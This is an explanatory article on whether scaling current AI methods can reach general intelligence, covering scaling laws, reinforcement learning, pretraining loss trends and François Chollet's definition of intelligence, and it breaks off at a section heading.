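# Whether scaling current AI architectures is enough for general intelligence, and François Chollet's view that generative AI is overhyped yet transformative

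## What "scaling current architectures alone" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, though definitions differ. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built their most capable systems largely by scaling up one family of methods, training bigger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Researchers disagree over whether further scaling will produce AGI or whether a new idea is needed first. Fortune (2025) noted that predictions that AGI is near help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and energy.

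François Chollet is among the best-known doubters. He wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and worked at Google for ten years before founding the company Ndea with Mike Knoop, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. He also created ARC-AGI, a series of tests using new puzzles that people can solve without special training, and with Knoop he started the ARC Prize, which pays for progress on them. TIME's 2024 profile *Francois Chollet* focuses on his claim that more data and computing power will not by themselves turn large language models into AGI. He also claims that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) will transform the economy, even though people expect too much of it too soon.

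The claim that scaling won't produce general intelligence and the claim that generative AI is overhyped don't imply each other. A technology can fall short of general intelligence and still take over much paid work. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet in 2024 whether automating most jobs would require AGI, Chollet conceded that it might not. Someone could also expect scaling to reach AGI by 2045 and still think this year's forecasts for next year are absurd.

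### How today's systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its input is a set of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer gives the result. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is useless. During training, the software computes a single error score, called the loss, after each batch of examples. It then works out which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly in that direction.

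Nearly all large language models (LLMs) use a network design called the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and blends in information from the relevant ones. A small network then processes each token's list separately. After dozens of these layers, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. Strictly speaking, "architecture" means how many layers there are, what each computes and how they connect.

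Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss at this stage with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token, averaged over a test text. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average and a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0, so better prediction means lower loss. Some researchers instead quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same as choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss falls in a regular way as models, data and compute grow, and scaling laws are the formulas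 researchers have fitted to this trend.

After pretraining, a model can reliably do little besides continue text, so developers train it further, mainly with reinforcement learning (RL). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure in an interview that Patel published in 2025 as *Ilya Sutskever*. The model receives a problem and works towards a solution through many reasoning steps or actions, sometimes hundreds of thousands. A grader scores the final solution, and that one score serves as the training signal for every step that led to it. The software then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the research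 firm SemiAnalysis, RL on language models worked best for verifiable tasks such as mathematics and coding, which have a clear test of success.

Developers can also use more computation after training, while the model answers. This is called test-time compute, and it can have a large effect. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 a puzzle.

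The harness is the software around the model that controls its tools, its memory and the information it receives between steps. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training makes that knowledge accessible, and the harness lets the model apply it.

### What each word leaves open

"Scaling" can refer to increasing different things. Sutskever told Patel that the word had shaped the field because people took it as an instruction, and for some years they scaled pretraining. Labs now scale RL as well, and Sutskever had heard that they use more compute for it than for pretraining. He said he would not even call that scaling. If someone finds a more productive way to train models with the same computers, he said, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether this is scaling or just a use of resources.

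The meaning of "current" depends on when the claim is made. Long reasoning trained by RL was new in late 2024 and is standard in 2026, so a claim about "current methods" covers more each year. "Architecture" can mean strictly the Transformer, or loosely the whole system, including its training stages and test-time search. "Enough" might mean enough in principle, with unlimited data and money, or enough with the resources actually available. Sutskever's doubt about pretraining is partly practical, since the stock of human text is finite.

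Small changes in wording have affected how people interpreted a well-known survey. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers about the prospects for AGI. Fortune reported that more than three-quarters thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* gave the figure as 76% of 475 respondents, but described the question as one about scaling up large language models. The survey question was about current AI approaches in general, so a respondent could think language models insufficient and still expect some combination of existing techniques to succeed. Fortune presented the survey as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, although he made only the narrower claim that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level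 AI.

### Three readings of "alone"

Most of the confusion comes from the word "alone", which people take in at least three ways.

| Reading | What may grow or change | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-only | Model size, data and compute in pretraining | AGI turns out to need other kinds of training |
| Whole-recipe | Everything labs now do: pretraining, RL, test-time compute | AGI turns out to need a principle outside that recipe |
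| Incremental | The whole recipe, plus gradual improvements in method and a better harness | AGI turns out to need a break that no series of small improvements would supply |

Critics mostly attack the pretraining-only reading, which few developers now defend. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, comes fairly close in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argues that the other methods in use are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. But OpenAI's own history shows that harnessing can add a lot. Pachocki published the loss of the company's successive base models (models after pretraining and before anything else). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's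 progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. The loss was measured on only a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The measurements also cannot show what larger pretraining runs would have achieved in those years, because OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining, as SemiAnalysis reports.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, clearly stated the whole-recipe reading in Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, when the first GPT model had just appeared, that progress depends little on clever techniques and mostly on about seven factors: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Predicting text is one such objective and reaching a goal by RL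 is another, so for Amodei the arrival of RL changed nothing essential. He had named RL in advance, so he did not simply stretch the hypothesis afterward to include it. But because the hypothesis allows any objective that scales, it is broad enough to cover many inventions that their inventors would call new ideas.

The incremental reading is broader still, and the sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 shows why people need it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that loss on OpenAI's test text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years'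 worth of ordinary research improvements all at once, and then ran larger training jobs on computers it already had. If gw is right, part of the jump came from scaling in the strict sense (more compute, same method) and part from better methods, with no single new principle involved. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large each part was. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of date, which would do much to answer that question.

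Sutskever's example of value functions is a borderline case. A value function estimates, partway through a task, whether things are going well, so that training need not wait for the final score, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that the move was bad. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but he told Patel that anything one can do with them one can also do without them, only more slowly. On the incremental reading, a value function is therefore a more efficient way to scale, while a strict reader would call it a change of method. Sutskever does not think value functions answer his deeper complaint, which is that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

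### Is a reasoning model scaling or a new idea?

Reasoning models are hard to classify under these definitions. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by RL, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months got its gains from later training and more RL compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their general capability scores were 127 and 149.

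Several facts support calling RL training "scaling". The underlying network already existed, and RL is older than language models; computers used it to master Go and chess. More RL also steadily improves performance. Amodei told Patel that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with the length of RL training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points, and that Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of tasks. He expects RL to follow the same path as pretraining, where GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise well. RL likewise started with contest problems and has since spread to code and many other tasks.

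Chollet drew the opposite conclusion from o3. GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI's first version, and o3 reached 75.7% even at the cheaper setting. In the ARC Prize report, he wrote that this "proves that architecture is everything", that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to such results, and that further progress was about new ideas. He acknowledged he was guessing about how o3 works. He supposed that it searches through many possible chains of reasoning at test time, guided by some evaluator, to assemble a new procedure for each puzzle, whereas older models could only retrieve stored ones. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training, so it was unclear how much the training affected the score.

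Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that heavier RL, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the gains. It also found no acceleration in that period on one coding measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML. Models there get five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL training had not focused on. This is only one benchmark, but the result is some evidence against the idea that RL raises ability as broadly as pretraining did.

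Amodei and Chollet could agree on the shared base model, the compute spent, the scores and even the mechanism, and still disagree about whether o3 is a case of scaling alone. Amodei classifies methods by their ingredients, and all of o3's are on his 2017 list. Chollet looks at what the finished system can do with an unfamiliar problem, which puts o3 in a different class from GPT-4. Because they disagree about when two methods count as the same, no further experiment on o3 would settle the question.

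A claim about scaling is much easier to test when it specifies a period and a method, as Chollet's verdict on o3 does. He said it was not enough to keep the same architecture and train larger models on more data, as was the practice from 2019 to 2023. Results on the first version of ARC-AGI support him. They leave open whether the methods of 2026, which have long included whatever was new about o3, also need something not yet invented.

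## The argument that scale is enough

The argument for scale took shape between 2019 and 2022, when scaling still meant pretraining. It runs in four steps:

1. Loss falls by a predictable amount as models, data and training compute grow.
2. Lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Developers can obtain enough data, chips, power and money to keep the loss falling.
4. At some point on the way down, the model's abilities amount to AGI.

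The first step has the best evidence, from hundreds of controlled training runs. The later steps have less evidence, and the fourth depends on a threshold that nobody has located.

### Origins of the argument

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computing power had always worked best in the end. Chess researchers had tried to program computers to think about positions as strong players do, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion. The same happened in Go twenty years later. Sutton called the lesson bitter because building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds progress back.

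People often cite the essay to support building larger language models, but Sutton did not recommend any particular kind of network. His claim is about which kinds of invention last, and someone had to invent the Transformer before more compute could improve it. In 2025, Sutton told Patel that language models rely heavily on human knowledge, in the form of human text, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

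The writer Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and otherwise much the same, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern argued that once a network design can absorb more data and compute, it will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour as it grows, because such behaviour is the easiest way to predict varied data. A model first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then facts. By then it predicts most text well, and its remaining errors fall where a good guess requires following a plot or an argument. Gwern therefore expected the last small reductions in loss to matter most.

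### How loss falls with scale

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, later of Anthropic, and his colleagues found that loss follows a power law, with each tenfold increase in compute lowering it by about 11%. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network made little difference over a wide range, which encouraged the belief that size matters more than design.

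In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters and which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that fit their length.

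DeepMind then tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, down from Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, up from 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The gain came entirely from using the same compute better, so even the classic work on scaling includes an improvement that came from an idea rather than from more compute.

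The paper also gives a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of intelligence will reliably produce the word that follows "My sister's name is". The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. Only these two terms, together called the reducible loss, can shrink.

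For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, for a total of 1.937. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens requires a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
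| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

A hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss, from 0.247 to 0.124, and the next hundredfold increase halves it again. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability estimate for the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and the best possible value is 18.5%. If the text were held at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 1.853, which is worse than the result in the second row.

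These constants are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind them for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found that the published formula did not fit those data adequately. Their own fit has E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the first two rows of the table become 1.974 and 1.886. The reducible loss falls by 56% instead of 50%, but the higher floor leaves less room for improvement. The floor also depends on the text. A similar fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), made on a collection of web pages called C4, puts it at about 1.87.

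Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted Hoffmann's formula only to training runs that used less compute, then used it to predict the larger runs. The formula describes the complete data set well, but it predicted poorly when the largest run in the test had 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and the errors grew as the gap widened. Hoffmann's team had already noticed a slight curve where a pure power law would give a straight line. So the first premise holds in direction and rough size for a step or two beyond known models. The bottom row of the table, which goes 10,000 times beyond them, should be read as an illustration rather than a forecast.

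### Does lower loss mean more ability?

Developers who train base models tend to think scale is enough. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team reasons that predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and that a model that compresses unseen data well must have found structure in that data. The same structure should help with other tasks, which would explain why small improvements in loss can bring large changes in behaviour.

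OpenAI's published figures broadly fit this account. According to Pachocki, the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. These increases are small compared with the difference in ability between a chatbot that made frequent arithmetic mistakes and a system that settles open problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

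He gave that range after seeing how earlier models turned out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People can use scaling laws to forecast the loss, but so far they have matched abilities to it only afterwards. This matters for the fourth step of the argument, because even a reliable curve can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive unless someone knows whether AGI corresponds to a particular loss, and if so, which one.

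A short calculation shows why the connection is so loose. Suppose that one token in 10,000 can be predicted only by careful reasoning, and that a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%. This would be an enormous gain in ability, but it would lower the average loss by just 0.00045, about the average weekly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026. Memorising common licence notices in computer code could lower the loss by the same amount without improving the model's reasoning. Gwern was therefore right that a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability, but the loss alone is not enough to tell whether a given change reflects such a gain.

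Benchmarks have a related weakness. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that base models score higher on tests whose wording overlaps more with their training text. When the researchers chose training documents to match a benchmark's vocabulary, accuracy on that benchmark rose. Some of the apparent link between loss and ability may therefore reflect familiar wording. The finding applies to base models answering without examples or further training, and it would poorly explain Pachocki's mathematical results, because no published answer existed.

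Models can also become more capable while their loss stays the same, as OpenAI's did before 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 that December. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. As an extreme example, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite loss on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there.

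These results weaken the pretraining-only reading much more than the whole-recipe reading, whose supporters never expected pretraining to do everything. But the whole-recipe reading needs a scaling law for RL as solid as the one for pretraining, and it does not have one. Epoch AI considers the data on RL scaling thin. It agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that, when a model can already solve a task with enough test-time compute, using more test-time compute is often more efficient than doing more RL training. RL can also make new tasks possible, in large part because it teaches the model to use longer chains of reasoning and more tool calls well. A longer answer costs more each time the model produces one, whereas a developer pays for pretraining once.

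### Data, power and money

Data is the nearest limit. The bottom row of the table requires 140 trillion tokens, and another hundredfold increase in compute on Hoffmann's recipe would require 1,400 trillion. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Commercial developers use up text even faster than Hoffmann's recipe implies. Hoffmann's results imply about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model billions of times often prefers a smaller model trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run.

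One way around the shortage is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over a data set lower the loss almost as much as the same quantity of new text. Beyond that, the benefit shrinks and eventually disappears. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would help nearly as much as 1,200 trillion tokens of new text, enough for roughly one more hundredfold step.

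Models can also write training data. This can work well for verifiable tasks, since a program can discard proofs that do not check and code that fails its tests. It is less clear how the method would supply good history or legal judgement, where no program can separate good examples from bad ones. RL also creates new data with each attempt at a problem. To that extent, a lack of human text is a problem for pretraining but not for the whole recipe.

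Power and chips looked less restrictive, at least for this decade. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that companies could probably train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. It expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. If Hoffmann's formula held that far, the reducible loss would fall to a quarter of its value at GPT-4's compute.

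Money becomes the obstacle after that. Every halving of the reducible loss takes a hundred times the compute, and chips do not become a hundred times cheaper in a few years, so most of the increase has to come from higher spending. Companies can multiply their spending several times while they are small relative to the economy, but they cannot keep doing so for decades. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. The third premise is therefore reasonable up to about 2030. Anyone whose argument needs another 10,000-fold increase in compute after that must also assume extraordinary revenue or much more efficient methods.

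### The end of pretraining, and 2026

Sutskever had been among the strongest believers in scale, and his change of mind drew wide attention. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and that scaling the right thing now mattered more than ever. A month later, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He explained that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, whose text he compared to a fossil fuel. In his 2025 interview with Patel he divided the field's recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thought a second age of research was beginning, with very large computers, and he doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

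OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining in the years when its loss figures were flat, so those figures are weaker confirmation than they seem. The clear exception was GPT-4.5, which Mowshowitz notes was a larger model. Its loss was lower, as the scaling laws predict.

Cotra and Denain dated the start of the sevenfold acceleration of 2026 to February by fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, excluding the newest internal model. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and said it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was more doubtful about using it as a limit on AI development, partly because it leaves out everything that RL adds. Lorica, discussing the reply, points out that a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more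 out of RL and time to find better ways to train.

The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The faster line covers well under a year of models, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also replaced its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that this distorts the chart. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate the progress made around 2024. The true early line would then be steeper, and the ratio would be smaller than seven. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The tokenizer change cannot easily explain the drop during 2026, since it happened two years earlier.

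Sutskever's claim that gains from pretraining had levelled off, read literally, was wrong about what came next. His NeurIPS sentence is harder to judge because it includes the words "as we know it". OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the 2026 improvement came from new human text, repeated text, model-written text or changes to the training method. If the company got past the data shortage by changing how it pretrains, Sutskever could fairly say that the old practice ended.

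### Does the faster fall favour scale or ideas?

A steep fall in pretraining loss is not necessarily evidence for scaling, because the scaling laws do not predict that the fall will accelerate. If compute grows by the same factor every year, they predict that the reducible loss will shrink by the same fraction each year, so the annual drop gets smaller. The annual drop can become seven times larger only if compute jumps suddenly or the method improves.

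The total fall in loss is less surprising than its timing. If the reducible loss on OpenAI's code halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, as in Hoffmann's formula, the compute needed to go from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the floor, which nobody knows. It would take about 6.5 times GPT-4's compute with a floor of 0.3, about 80 times with a floor of 0.6, and about 300 times with a floor of 0.65. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, or 100 to 200 times over the three years and a few months between the two models. Unless the floor is quite high, ordinary growth in compute could have produced the whole fall, and the loss would have come down gradually if OpenAI's pretraining had worked throughout.

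That fits gw's view that OpenAI caught up on delayed work. This view rests partly on a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about the model that arrived around March 2026. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs last three to four months, and gw estimates that five or six months separated that model from GPT-6.2, long enough for another large run. If gw is right, the underlying trend may hardly have changed, and it would be a mistake to extend the 2026 slope into 2027. Others suspect that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, as Cotra (2026) argues of Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Both causes could be at work.

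Broader measures of ability give some support to the catch-up story. If pretraining drives ability and suddenly began improving seven times as fast, general capability scores should also have turned sharply upward, but they did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggested on December 5 that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain why the loss breaks from its trend while the capability indexes ECI and MCI do not. This is still a hypothesis, but the mismatch itself is a problem for anyone who treats loss as a direct measure of intelligence.

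Progress on the capability indexes has also sped up, at times that point to RL. In late 2026 the LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was the same RL effect a year later. If so, the clearest accelerations in general ability followed a new training method that companies then scaled up, and both accelerations came before the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

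A deeper reason the question has no clean answer is that many ideas help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few parts of a large network. Using invented numbers, he supposes that the design saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that adopts the design and then builds a bigger computer gets a gain that neither step would have produced alone. That gain can't be divided into a share due to the idea and a share due to the compute, because the contribution of each depends on the other.

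Davidson describes how a company could measure what its new methods would have achieved with the old amount of compute. It would train a model with its 2026 methods on a 2025 compute budget, then use the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to find how much compute they would have needed to do equally well. If they would have needed 2.5 times the budget, better methods alone would have been worth a factor of 2.5, and the rest of the year's progress would have required more compute. A factor close to one for OpenAI's models would favour scaling in the strict sense. A factor of ten would suggest that Sutskever's age of research had arrived, but within the scaling process he expected to end. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

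## Definitions of general intelligence, and Chollet's in particular

Whether scaling can reach AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the term, traces "AGI" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 to little notice. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently proposed it as a book title. He and his colleagues wanted a name for machines with general ability, because by then "artificial intelligence" also covered chess programs and spam filters.

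Current definitions differ mainly in what they measure. Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, OpenAI looks at the paid work it can do, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scores it on a list of mental abilities.

### Skill and the process that produces it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill, which is how well a system performs a particular task, from intelligence, which is the process of acquiring skills. If two systems have the same knowledge and practice, the one that gains more skill is more intelligent. People confuse skill with intelligence because in humans they go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general ability that would have worked for many other subjects. A machine can play just as well using methods that work for little else. Deep Blue, the winning chess computer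 of 1997, was useful only for chess and similar board games.

According to Chollet, developers can make a system skilled at a task in two ways. They can build in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or supply huge amounts of practice, which he calls experience. Deep Blue relied on priors, while OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, relied on experience. OpenAI Five beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

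Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores every situation it has encountered along with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar one on record. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, but it would still fail in a situation unlike its records, however many records it had.

Chollet uses the same distinction to answer the common complaint that critics redefine intelligence every time a machine succeeds at something. He argues that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who worked out how to write it.

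### How far a skill stretches

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet distinguishes several degrees of it. A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs shows local generalisation, because the task and the kind of picture stay the same. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including events that the system's creators did not foresee. One example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier situations. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other animals, and he placed machine learning at the local level.

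He also argues that a fair test of a machine needs tasks that are new to its developers as well as to the machine. Developers who have seen a test can solve it themselves and write the solution into the program, as a researcher did in the 1960s with ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests.

### The formula

Chollet turns these ideas into a formula. In simplified form, the intelligence *I* of a system is:

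I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- The average runs over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. For human-like intelligence, the scope is the range of tasks that people can learn.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and w is the value someone places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only courses after which the system reaches θ, so a system that often fails gets a lower score.
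- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is high when doing well in training is poor preparation for the test.
- P stands for priors, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience (and has nothing to do with the E in the scaling formula). It is the amount of new and relevant information that the training examples offer, as a multiple of the information in the solution.

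"Solution" here means the shortest computer program that performs the task at level θ, and Chollet measures information by the length of such programs. He illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD) with points on a line, which a program must label true or false after two training examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit both examples is "true if the number is above zero". If the test contains −0.1 and the correct label is true, this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. GD measures how much one would need to add to the short rule, given what the system already contains, to get a program that passes.

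No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so nobody can calculate *I* exactly. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, and says that other definitions may be just as valid for other purposes. Test designers therefore need a simpler measure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the third test in his series, measures efficiency by the number of moves players need to solve a game the first time they encounter it.

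### Equal skill, unequal intelligence

Suppose two systems learn to sort insurance claims equally well, one from 10 examples and the other from 10 million. Neither knows anything relevant at the start, so P is 0 for both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let GD be 0.5, set w × θ to 1, and assume both always succeed in the end. Each example contains information worth a tenth of the solution.

The fast learner absorbs everything and finishes after 10 examples, so its E is 1. The slow learner absorbs only a millionth of what each example offers. Chollet counts all the information offered, even if the learner doesn't retain it, so he counts the same material again each time the slow learner fails to absorb it. Its E is about 950,000, slightly under a million because less than a tenth of the solution is left to learn towards the end.

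A third system has 90% of the solution built in by its developers as priors, so it needs just one example to learn the rest.

| Learner | Examples | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 10 million | 0 | about 950,000 | 0.5 | about 0.0000005 |
| Prepared | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

The prepared system learns from the fewest examples but scores well below the fast learner. Its P and E also add up to 1, but its GD cannot exceed 0.1 because only a tenth of the solution was missing at the start. In practice the slow learner would do even worse than the table shows, because ten million examples would probably include nearly every kind of claim in the test. A program that fits them would need little alteration, which would lower GD.

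*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, finds that in practice, systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. However, it measures efficiency by cost, which is only a rough stand-in for the information in Chollet's formula.

### Definitions by work and by mental abilities

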